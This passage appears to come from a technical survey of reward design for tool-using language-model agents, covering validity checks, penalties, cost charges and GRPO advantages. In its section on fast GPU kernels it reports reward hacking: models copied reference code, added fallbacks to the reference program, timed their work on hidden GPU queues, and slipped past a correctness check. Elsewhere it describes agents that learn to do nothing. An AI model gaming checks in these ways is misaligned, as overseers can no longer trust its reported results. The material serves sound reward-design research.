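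Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, remove this credit. For a reference call $g$ and an agent's call $p$, their score is

$$s(g,p) = \begin{cases} w_n + w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{same parameter names}] + w_\theta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{same names and values}] & \text{if the tool is the same} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The reward averages the scores of the best matches over the reference calls, and a small separate term rewards the output format. The cancelled order now earns 0. Run D's refund still earns 0.7, because the tool and parameter names are right, and the whole run would average 0.9.

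Liu and colleagues compared rewards while keeping the model and training data the same:

| Reward | API-Bank, with task selection | API-Bank, all tasks | BFCL V3, with task selection | BFCL V3, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MATCH* | 72.2% | 66.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| *ToolRL* | 65.3% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.8% | 60.5% | 57.4% | 53.9% |

API-Bank and BFCL V3 test tool calling. With "task selection", each round of training concentrated on tasks of suitable difficulty, which the method estimates from the rewards themselves. The gated score did best in every column, but without task selection its lead over *ToolRL* on API-Bank shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because *MATCH* requires an exact set of parameter names and gives no credit for getting only some of the values right, whereas *ToolRL* gives partial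 credit for both.

### Graded credit

A designer can instead let the reward rise with the share of checks passed. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by subtracting the broken rules' share of the total weight from 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this score as half of the reward. On workflow patterns absent from the training data, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. The other half of the reward scored the answer and the run's similarity to a reference run, so the gains can't all be attributed to the compliance score.

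Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, use graded credit for an agent that answers questions about data by writing and running code. One part of its reward is the share of the run's $T$ steps that execute:

$$R_{\text{process}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\text{step } t \text{ executes successfully}]$$

For the other two parts of the reward, language models score the final answer and the inferences the agent draws from its results. With all three parts, the trained model averaged 73.7 on four benchmarks, and the evidence it recorded supported 87.6% of the claims in its answers. With a reward for the final answer alone, these figures were 65.4 and 76.5%, worse than the 70.4 and 85.3% without reinforcement learning. Rewarding steps clearly helped here, but the experiment removed the execution and inference scores together, so it doesn't show how much the share of executed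 steps contributed.

### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for each violation. *ToolRLA* (2026) subtracts 10 from the reward of any run that breaks a compliance rule. An otherwise perfect run scores about −7, lower than any run that complies, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and adds a small credit when the agent takes a required step. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out with shell commands, this reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for training on outcomes alone, a difference within the variation between training runs. The agent took about 13 productive actions per run instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive.

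However, penalties can teach an agent to do nothing. In a group of three runs like C and one run that refunds more than the customer paid, all four fail the task, so their outcome rewards are 0. A penalty of 1 for the excessive refund gives the three idle runs advantages of +0.58 and the other run −1.73, so the update makes idleness more likely. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero every time. They recommend penalizing only specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive to act.

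Rewarding success as well as obedience to the rules doesn't always stop an agent from avoiding actions its task requires. Yu trained agents on pairs of runs of the same task, in which the preferred run succeeded without a violation and the rejected run contained a forbidden call. On tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the tool results, the share of runs with violations fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. It fell only to 31.9% when the rejected runs had failed without a violation, so most of the improvement came from the rule checks. But the agent stopped creating calendar events, which some travel tasks required. Its success on those tasks fell from 64.3% to zero in the only training run with a breakdown by task. After similar training on airline tasks, an agent made no database changes in any of 60 runs. It still passed 31.7% of them because some tasks should leave the database unchanged.

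### Letting the environment refuse

If the environment refuses every action that breaks a rule, the reward doesn't need a term for that rule. *VeriGraph* handles one of its rules this way. The agent uses a command called `bind` to attach a statement in words to a computed value, and the software accepts the command only if the value exists. Jin and colleagues therefore don't separately reward the agent for basing statements on data. The software can't check whether the statement describes the value correctly, so an agent could still label a revenue figure as profit.

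A program between the agent and its tools can enforce permission rules by blocking any call that breaks one and returning an error identifying the broken rule. The agent can then try something else. In *NOMOS*, this reduced the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline agent made a third as many changes but succeeded at least as often, because many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the result.

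Refusals work better when the agent can recover from them. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of blocking calls on seven models. Warning the agent, but letting the call through if the agent repeated it, improved compliance for five models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule gave worse results for four models than either warnings or no blocking.

Blocking forbidden calls doesn't change the model, which may keep attempting them. The program had to step in during 39.2% of runs before Yu's training and 8.8% afterwards. An overly strict rule also blocks legitimate work. One rule set in *NOMOS* let an agent in a workplace chat system write only to people, channels and links that the user had named. It stopped every attack tested, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3% because those tasks often required the agent to look up the recipient or link.

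### Where validity rewards fail

Agents usually learn the simple checks early. Abdelaziz and colleagues graded each call's validity on three levels, and this score leveled off well before their model reliably chose the right tools. Paprunia and colleagues cut the reward for valid JSON from 0.5 to 0.125 for the same reason. Once every run passes a check, the check adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects the advantages.

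Harmless calls can also earn validity rewards. *SEARL* (2026) gives a bonus for each tool call that executes and returns a valid output. Adding up such bonuses in the refund task would give run B nine and run A three. Averaging over the calls would remove run B's advantage, but an agent could still raise its average by adding harmless calls to a run that contains a failed one.

A validity score can rise without the agent completing any more tasks. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (*AT-AT*, 2026) rewrote the descriptions of tools at Netflix and gave each failed run a score equal to half the fraction of its tool calls that returned no error. On one server, tool errors fell from 73 to 37 and the average score rose from 22.3% to 35.1%, but the agent completed none of the five test tasks either before or after the change. The researchers were testing tools rather than training an agent, but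 if this score had been used as a training reward, the agent would have earned a higher reward without completing any tasks.

Hard gates have the opposite problem, because a weak model may never get past them. If each step has a 70% chance of being well formed and one malformed call ends the run, only 0.08% of 20-step runs reach the end. Almost every group of runs then has equal rewards and provides no training signal. Paprunia and colleagues' strict gate may have worked because even their weakest model produced valid JSON 73% of the time before training, and each attempt was a single response. Developers can also teach the format by example before starting reinforcement learning, as Jin and colleagues did with about 36,000 examples.

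The most serious gaps occur when a policy rule is left out of the checking program. Of the 40 forbidden changes that the *NOMOS* program let through on retail tasks, 21 broke one of two policy clauses missing from its rule list. One clause limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The researchers' hand-written checker, which they used to count violations, also missed both kinds of mistake. They noticed only after comparing a language model's verdicts on a sample of 160 changes with the records. Correcting the checker raised the measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

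The shop's three rules have the same gap. None of them covers the refund method, and run D passes them all. Even a rule like the retailer's, which allows refunds to the original payment method or a gift card, might permit store credit.

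## Charging for computation

The reward has to penalize computation to rank run A above run B, so the designer must first choose what to measure. A program can count the agent's tokens and tool calls, time the run, or add up the prices of paid services. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the cost of a run as the number of tokens the model writes times a price per token, plus the cost of the tools, the memory system and any retries.

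These units can rank the same runs differently. Counting calls gives a lookup in the shop's own database the same weight as a query to an expensive financial data service. Four simultaneous calls take less time than four in a row but cost the same money. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the servers are, so two identical runs can get different scores. Most designs therefore count calls or tokens, which the training code can measure exactly.

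### Why a call costs more than itself

The model rereads the conversation at every turn, so each tool result adds to the input of all later turns. Suppose the instructions and request take up $p$ tokens and each of $n$ calls adds $r$ more. By the end of the run, the model has read

$$(n+1)\,p + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens. If $p$ is 1,000 and $r$ is 500, the model reads 7,000 tokens in run A and 32,500 in run B. Run B has three times as many calls but 4.6 times as much reading. (Many systems store their computations on earlier text and reuse them, which makes rereading cheaper but not free.)

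In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured calls and token use on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. For each question, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model made 8.26 calls, wrote about 1,900 tokens and read about 104,000. Training that reduced its calls by 59% also reduced the number of tokens it read by 67%.

### When a call is worth its price

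Suppose a correct result is worth 1 and every call costs $\lambda$. If the agent's chance of success is $p_0$ without a certain call and $p_1$ with it, the expected rewards are $p_0$ and $p_1 - \lambda$. The call pays only if

$$p_1 - p_0 > \lambda.$$

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *To Call or Not to Call* and point out that a call can raise accuracy by at most $1 - p_0$, where $p_0$ is the agent's accuracy without the call. If the penalty for a call is 0.1, an agent that is already right 95% of the time should never make it, because it can gain at most 0.05.

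One study measured the gain from web search by having models answer the same questions without searching and with a compulsory search. One test had 500 questions about people, places and other entities. Without searching, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave answers of low or middling factual accuracy to 350 of them, and searching improved 44% of those answers. Its other 150 answers were already highly accurate, and searching made 32% of them worse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better option for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.94 and required searches on only 39% of questions. A good cost penalty therefore has to change which calls the agent makes as well as how many.

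In a task with several steps, the rule applies to groups of calls. None of the three refund calls helps the customer on its own, and together they are worth making only if their probability of success is above $3\lambda$.

### Flat prices

The simplest design subtracts $\lambda$ for every call, whatever the result. The refund runs then score as follows:

| Run | Correct? | Score at λ = 0.1 | Advantage | Score at λ = 0.2 | Advantage |
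| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0.7 | +1.58 | 0.4 | +1.36 |
| B | yes | 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.8 | −1.15 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.34 | 0 | +0.52 |
| D | no | −0.3 | −1.17 | −0.6 | −0.73 |

With the lower computation penalty, the update already slightly discourages run B, although run B is correct. With the higher penalty, the update reinforces run C, in which the agent lies to the customer but makes no calls.

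*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a flat penalty of 0.1 for calling a translation tool. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on questions in 22 languages and could call the tool up to twice per question. On multiple-choice questions in languages with little training data, the model scored 76.0% when trained without the penalty. With the penalty, it almost stopped translating and scored 48.7%, about the same as before training (49.3%).

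The break-even rule doesn't predict this. When calls were free, the model made about 1.3 per question, and its accuracy was 27 points higher. At the flat price, those calls would have reduced the reward by 0.13, so translating would have earned more even after the charge. The rule describes the best policy for a given price, but training can settle on a worse one. Every value of $\lambda$ the researchers tried led to the same low level of tool use. The flat price discourages calls just as much in French, where the model rarely needs a translation, as in Hausa, where it often does.

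### Hard budgets and thresholds

A hard budget makes calls free up to a limit. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, give every tool a price and define the reward as

$$R = J \cdot \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t \text{cost}(a_t) \le B\Big],$$

where $J$ is the quality of the answer and $B$ the budget. With a budget of five calls, run A scores 1 and run B scores 0, but a correct run with five calls scores as much as run A. If every correct run in a group exceeds the budget, all of them score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

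Telling a model its budget isn't enough to make it use that budget well. Liu, Tian and colleagues found that strong models often overspent on retries even when they saw the remaining budget after each call. More advanced reasoning models complied with the budget better but became too cautious. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt of their untrained 9B model, its success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4% and it made slightly more calls.

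Training works better. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search agents under limits of one to five searches, and the environment blocked any further searches. They first lowered the limit gradually from five to one, showing the agent at each turn how many searches it had left. Later they told it only the total, and more often used the limits at which it did badly. With a limit of five, a 7B model averaged 43.1% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, its accuracy kept rising, from about 40% to 42%, when the limit was raised to eight, which was higher than any limit used in training.

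A threshold replaces the sudden loss of reward with a slope. For a run's total length $L$ and a target $L_{\text{tar}}$, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, use

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & L \le L_{\text{tar}} \\ \max\left(0,\ \dfrac{2L_{\text{tar}} - L}{L_{\text{tar}}}\right) & L > L_{\text{tar}} \end{cases}$$

so the credit falls to zero at twice the target. They treat the cost of tools the same way and average the two. (Abdelaziz and colleagues also charge only for calls above a budget.) With a target of four calls, run A would earn the full credit for tools and run B none. Run C would earn it too, because Yuan and colleagues give this credit to failed runs as well as successful ones.

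A length limit can lower accuracy on hard problems, because correct solutions to them are often long. The baseline for *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, penalized any solution that reached the length limit unfinished, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Leaving the unfinished solutions out of the updates raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. Later in the same experiment, adding a penalty that grew gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. These results suggest that the abrupt penalty caused the harm and that a length penalty does not always lower accuracy.

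### Comparison with the most frugal correct run

Budgets and thresholds require someone to decide how many calls a task needs. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) avoids this with OTC, a method that uses the smallest number of calls among the group's correct runs as the standard. In the refund group that number is three, so OTC would reward run A more than run B without needing a reference solution. On several question-answering benchmarks, OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

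Sun and colleagues use a similar comparison as part of their reward. For a correct run with $n$ searches, it is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = 1 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min} + \xi},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches in any correct run of the group, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A wrong run gets 0. Run A would score 1 and run B almost 0.

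A lucky guess can distort a standard based on the correct run with the fewest calls. A model that can't read a multiple-choice question with four options still guesses correctly a quarter of the time. If four runs in a group answer without translating, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right. When that happens, the standard becomes zero calls, and every useful translation counts as waste. As the model translates less, such guesses make up more of its correct answers, so training continues to discourage translation. In *Translate-R1*, the model scored 50.2% with OTC on the questions where it had scored 76.0% when calls were not penalized.

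OTC did better in Ye and colleagues' experiments on GAIA, whose answers are harder to guess. At three model sizes, it cut calls by 39% to 50% and kept the success rate at or slightly above the untrained model's level. But the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, had learned to search too little for other tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles, its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

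### More pressure where the agent succeeds

Several methods weaken the penalty on tasks that the agent finds hard, judging difficulty by the share of the group's runs that fail. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, call this share $d$ and change a run's reward $R$ to

$$\tilde R = \big[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta (n - n_{\min})}\big]\,R.$$

Half of the refund runs fail, so $d$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, run B's reward falls from 1 to 0.77. If three quarters of the group had failed, the reward would fall only to 0.89. The method also forbids tools in at least two of the 16 runs in each group, to test whether the model can succeed without them.

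Compared with ordinary GRPO, Chen and colleagues' method raised a 7B model's average score on four sets of knowledge questions from 46.8 to 51.6 and cut its calls from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls didn't fall (0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with their method). The penalty may not explain all of the gain, because the method also changes how strongly each token affects the update.

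Sun and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect better. They multiply the weight of the efficiency reward by the group's accuracy. On one benchmark, accuracy was 37.5% with this method, 35.4% with the weight fixed at its maximum, and 34.8% with no efficiency reward. Even the fixed weight didn't reduce accuracy there, perhaps because an agent with a hard limit on searches has to avoid wasting them.

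*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) identifies a problem that these adjustments do not solve. When every run in a group is correct, only the penalty for computation distinguishes their rewards. In a group of four correct runs, where three make three calls each and one makes four, a fixed penalty per call gives the longer run an advantage of −1.73, however small $\lambda$ is. The update then discourages a correct solution as strongly as if it had been the group's only failure.

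They compute one advantage from correctness and another from the amount of computation used, and limit the second to slightly less than the first plus a small constant. The penalty applies only to correct runs, and only when more than 20% of the group succeeds. On GSM8K, their 7B model almost stopped using Python, dropping from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME, its calls per problem fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, another competition, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

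### Charging only when the tool is unnecessary

Jayarao and colleagues go further and charge nothing until the model has shown that it can do without the tool. If $S$ is the number of correct runs in the group that made no call, the reward becomes

$$r_i' = \begin{cases} r_i - \lambda\,\tilde w_i & \text{if } S \ge K \text{ and some correct run used the tool} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

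The adjustment applies only to correct runs, and $\tilde w_i$ measures how far a run's tool use is above or below their average. The charge applies only when at least $K$ runs in a group answer correctly without the tool, so lucky guesses are unlikely to trigger it. Suppose $K$ is 3 and four runs answer without the tool. If the model is guessing among four options, the charge applies in only 5% of groups. If it understands the language and is right 90% of the time, the charge applies in 95%.

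The table gives the share of the reward earned and, in brackets, the share of the two permitted calls that the model used:

| Questions | Untrained | Free calls | Flat price | OTC | Gated price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, common languages | 82.3% (0%) | 82.3% (77%) | 82.0% (0%) | 82.7% (0%) | 80.7% (20%) |
| Multiple choice, rarer languages | 49.3% (1%) | 76.0% (66%) | 48.7% (1%) | 50.2% (2%) | 74.5% (48%) |
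| Mathematics, common languages | 64.3% (1%) | 64.3% (88%) | 65.7% (1%) | 66.0% (2%) | 65.3% (27%) |
| Mathematics, rarer languages | 30.1% (7%) | 62.8% (93%) | 51.5% (28%) | 42.2% (23%) | 61.2% (56%) |

The gated price kept nearly all the benefit of translation in the rarer languages and removed most of the unnecessary translation calls in the common ones. The other two designs scored up to two points higher on multiple-choice questions in common languages, where it is hardly ever best to call for a translation. The gated price also worked on nine languages absent from training. In the rarer of these, it kept 94% of the gain that uncharged translation gave on multiple-choice questions.

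However, this gate would have no effect on the refund task. No run can refund the card without calling a tool, so $S$ is always 0 and run B's repeated lookups are not penalized. The design works when the agent may not need the tool at all, but it doesn't discourage extra calls on a task that always needs some.

### A reference budget for each task

*CARE-PO* addresses that kind of waste. Ye and colleagues began with 221 GAIA runs from two untrained models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A judge model marked a call as removable if deleting it, or merging it with a neighbouring call, would leave the evidence for the answer intact. It marked 68.0% of all calls as removable, and 82.8% of the runs contained at least one. The larger model's runs had removable calls nearly as often as the smaller one's. Some of this waste can be identified only in hindsight, since an agent can't always know that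 a search will find nothing.

The researchers sorted the waste into three forms, which can occur in the same run:

| Form of waste | Share of wasteful runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls that add no useful information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Ignoring a useful clue and searching elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one run, only five of 20 calls advanced the task. The link to the table with the answer appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. A per-call penalty accounts correctly for the most common form of waste but misses much of the harm from the other two.

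Before training, a judge model reduces a successful run of each task to its essential steps. The number of steps is the task's reference budget, $B$, and the judge also lists the evidence those steps must find. A second prompt checks the estimate. Unlike OTC's standard, the budget stays the same as the agent's runs get shorter. The cost of a run is

$$u = \frac{n + n_{\text{repeat}}}{B} + (1 - E),$$

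where $n$ is the number of calls, $n_{\text{repeat}}$ is the number that exactly repeat an earlier one, and $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. Repeated calls therefore count twice. Missing all the evidence costs one whole budget, so an agent can't save anything by guessing.

The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big]$$

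Here $c$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, $b$ sets the partial credit for a failed run that found evidence, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for each call. The efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and $b$ is below one third, so no failed run can outscore a correct one.

For the refund task, suppose the budget is three calls and the listed evidence is the customer record and the payment details. Run A's charge equals the budget, and it scores 1. Run B makes nine calls, six of them repeats, so its charge is five times the budget and it scores about 0.5. Run C finds no evidence and scores 0. Run D finds all the evidence but gets only partial credit of 0.3 with the larger of the paper's two main settings for $b$.

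The training prompts sometimes ask for low or high effort, and a call costs 2.25 times as much in the low setting. Users can then choose between the two settings of a single trained model. On GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three runs, the success rates and calls per question were:

| Model size | Untrained | OTC | *CARE-PO*, low effort | *CARE-PO*, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
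| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

For the 9B model, more than half of the saving at low effort came from runs that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit. Almost all runs that reached this limit had failed. But the judge model classified 21% of the calls that training removed as necessary.

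That loss matters more on tasks with fewer unnecessary calls. On four other question-answering benchmarks, the 27B model's success didn't differ significantly from the untrained model's, and the 4B model's was no worse. The 9B model did worse on all four at both low and high effort. On 2Wiki, for example, its success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and 70.4% with high effort. Ye and colleagues explain that most of these questions need only two steps, so there are few calls to remove before the necessary ones. The training tasks may also have contributed, because the researchers chose only tasks with many calls to cut, where the original run had at least twice as many calls as the reference budget.

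### Collapse to no tool calls

Charging an agent for tool calls can teach it to stop using tools. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC, its calls fell to 0.01 per run after 300 updates, a later point in training than the OTC results above. In a longer training run, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success on the training tasks also fell. This collapse did not occur with OTC at 4B or 9B.

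Collapse can begin before the agent has learned to use its tools well. Suppose an agent attempts the refund with three calls and succeeds 20% of the time. At 0.1 per call, its average reward for trying is −0.1, while run C earns 0. The agent learns to give up, although with practice it could have earned 0.7. Lucky answers without tools have the same effect, as in *Translate-R1*. Once every run in a group makes no calls, the cost term is the same for all of them, so comparing them does not teach the agent to use its tools again.

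*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial collapse in an agent that watches live video. The agent can answer immediately, zoom in, search earlier footage or wait for more. After training with a penalty for extra images, a 7B model never zoomed in. Blurry images are often enough to guess a multiple-choice answer, so the penalty favours guessing.

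The 7B model was also rewarded for evidence that makes the right answer more likely. A fixed copy of the model computes the probability of the correct answer without the evidence and then with it. If the agent's final answer is correct, the reward grows with the increase in probability. This directly estimates the benefit of a call, which the break-even rule compares with the charge for it. With this reward, the 7B model zoomed in on 12.3% of questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 57.8% to 62.6%. A newer 8B model zoomed in on 15.1% of questions even without the reward, so the same charge doesn't cause collapse in every model.

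Ye and colleagues also add the original successful run to every group. It raises the group's average when the agent's own runs fail without making calls, so those runs receive negative advantages. With this addition and the charge for missing evidence, fewer than 3% of runs late in training made no calls at any model size. When the evidence charge was removed at 9B, the model's success barely changed and it made slightly more calls. Since OTC didn't collapse at 9B either, that test doesn't show which of the two measures prevented collapse at 27B.

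### Rewarding fast programs

Sometimes the running time that matters is that of the program the agent writes. A common example is a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. *Kevin* (2025), on a model trained to write kernels, defines the reward for a correct kernel as

$$R = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

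and gives an incorrect one 0. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference program scores 2.3. Unlike the efficiency factor in *CARE-PO*, this reward has no upper limit, so a faulty time measurement can be worth far more than a real improvement.

The model first found ways to avoid writing working kernels. It copied the reference program, which earned a reward of 1.3 for a correct result at the original speed, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to the reference program when the kernel failed. The developers then gave 0 to any answer that relied on the reference library's functions or contained no kernel.

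Other systems exploited flaws in how their speed was measured. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the test program timed only the GPU's main queue of work. The model learned to move its computation to additional queues, so the timer stopped before the work was done. Of the 250 programs it produced, 82 did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Making the timer wait for all queues removed the advantage.

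A reward for fast kernels also needs a sound correctness check. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said generated kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that some of them were not faster. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

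## Combining correctness, validity and cost in one reward

GRPO needs one advantage per run, so the training code must combine the scores for correctness, validity and cost into one number. Most designs take one of four forms. In the table, $c$ is 1 if the money is back on the card and 0 if not, $n$ is the number of tool calls, and $\bar n$ is the group's average, 3.75. The weights are illustrative.

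| Design | Reward | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | $c - 0.15\,n$ | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Gate | $c + 0.3\,c\,(1 - n/20)$ | 1.26 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | $c \cdot \dfrac{1}{1 + n/\bar n}$ | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint | $c - \lambda_t\,n$, where $\lambda_t$ changes until the runs meet a budget | varies | varies | varies | varies |

### When a sum ranks failure above success

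Run B earns 1 point for refunding the card but loses 1.35 for its nine calls, so it scores −0.35. Run C did nothing and scores 0. As with the flat penalty of 0.2 per call, the update reinforces run C (an advantage of +0.16) and discourages run B (−0.74).

A lower price avoids this. Suppose the validity score lies between 0 and 1 and has weight $w$. The worst correct run fails every validity check and makes the maximum number of calls, $n_{\max}$, so it scores $1 - \lambda n_{\max}$. The best failed run makes no calls and breaks no rules, so it scores $w$. The sum keeps every success above every failure only if

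$$w + \lambda\, n_{\max} < 1.$$

With a validity weight of 0.2 and a limit of 20 calls, $\lambda$ has to stay below 0.04, so runs A and B differ by less than 0.24. A few long tasks in the training set can therefore require a low $\lambda$ for all the short ones.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared sum and product rewards for training on reasoning tasks, with length as the cost. With a sum, answers shortened rapidly and the task reward fell at every value of $\lambda$ they tried. With a product, the task reward kept rising. They explain that with a sum, the model can gain reward by shortening its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

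### Gates and products

A gate applies the cost term only to correct runs. If correctness is either 0 or 1, a gate is also a product, because $c - \lambda c n$ equals $c\,(1 - \lambda n)$. Neither a gate nor a product guarantees that successes outscore failures. With a gated penalty of 0.15 per call, run B would still score −0.35, below run C. The gate in the table avoids this because it adds a bonus for unused calls instead of subtracting a penalty for used ones.

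Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, use a gated penalty, which applies only to correct answers. They found that reasoning models often keep rechecking an answer after they first reach it, and that this rechecking took up about 40% of one model's reasoning. Their reward for a correct answer is $1 - \beta L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens of rechecking, and the reward for a wrong answer is 0. They chose $\beta$ so that a typical correct answer, with about 1,400 such tokens, would still have a positive reward. At the higher of the two values they used, $\beta = 0.0005$, a correct answer with more than 2,000 such tokens would score below a wrong one.

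A gate also changes the baseline that a correct run is compared with. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that failed runs, which score 0, lower the group's average length charge, and calls this dilution. Runs A and B make six calls on average, and each call carries a gated charge of 0.05. The group's mean reward includes only half of their average charge, because failed runs add no charge, so run B's length is judged as if three calls were normal. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, run B therefore loses 0.3 for its length, instead of the 0.15 it would lose in a comparison with run A alone.

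Products are more useful than gates when failed runs can earn partial credit. In Ye and colleagues' product, the limit on partial credit, $b$, depends on the range of the efficiency factor, from $1-\lambda$ to $1+\lambda$. (Here $\lambda$ sets the range of the factor and is not a price per call.) A correct result has a value of 1, so even a very wasteful success scores at least $1-\lambda$. A failed run has a value of at most $b$, so it scores at most $b(1+\lambda)$. Every success outscores every failure if $b(1+\lambda) < 1-\lambda$, or

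$$b < \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit on $b$ is one third. If $b$ were 0.5 instead, a failure that used little computation could score close to 0.75, while a success that used a lot could score only 0.5. Raising $\lambda$ to reward efficiency more strongly leaves less room for partial credit, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ the limit on $b$ falls to one ninth.

Multiplying the correctness score by a cost factor also works only if the score is never negative. The *ToolRL* score runs from −3 to 3, so halving a score of −3 as a penalty for waste would raise it to −1.5. A wasteful failed run would then get a higher reward than an efficient failed run, so a designer would have to shift the scale before multiplying.

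Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor of $1/(1+\alpha\ell/\bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is an answer's length, $\bar\ell$ the group's average length and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. After 800 updates, their model scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME with 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for GRPO without a length term. On MATH-500 it scored 88.7%, compared with 60.5% for a gated penalty from earlier work and 76.0% for a weaker setting of that penalty. Multiplication alone can't explain this gap, because gates and products are equivalent when answers are either right or wrong. The two methods also measure length differently, and Li, Lou and colleagues limit the penalty so that typical good answers keep a positive advantage.

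### Why a tiny penalty can act at full strength

The problem that Fang and Sun found in groups of correct runs follows from GRPO's formula. For runs A and B alone, the sum gives 0.97 and 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.01$, and 0.997 and 0.991 at $\lambda = 0.001$. Their advantages are +1 and −1 at both prices, because $\lambda$ cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda\,(n_i - \bar n)}{\lambda\,\sigma_n} = -\frac{n_i - \bar n}{\sigma_n}$$

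Here $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the number of calls. The problem also affects gates and products, because every run in the group has the same correctness score.

In a group with failures, the computation penalty has the effect the designer would expect. With all four refund runs and $\lambda = 0.01$, run B's advantage is +0.94. Training with the same penalty therefore strongly reinforces run B in one group and strongly discourages it in another. Groups without failures become common as the agent improves. If it succeeds 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct runs.

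Right-or-wrong rewards alone don't cause this trouble. When eight runs include at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by it makes the scale of the advantages vary between groups of runs by a factor of at most 1.51. But when all eight runs have the same result, adding even a tiny cost penalty produces a full-strength update where there would have been none. If the differences in cost are mostly chance, that update is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum variance of GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

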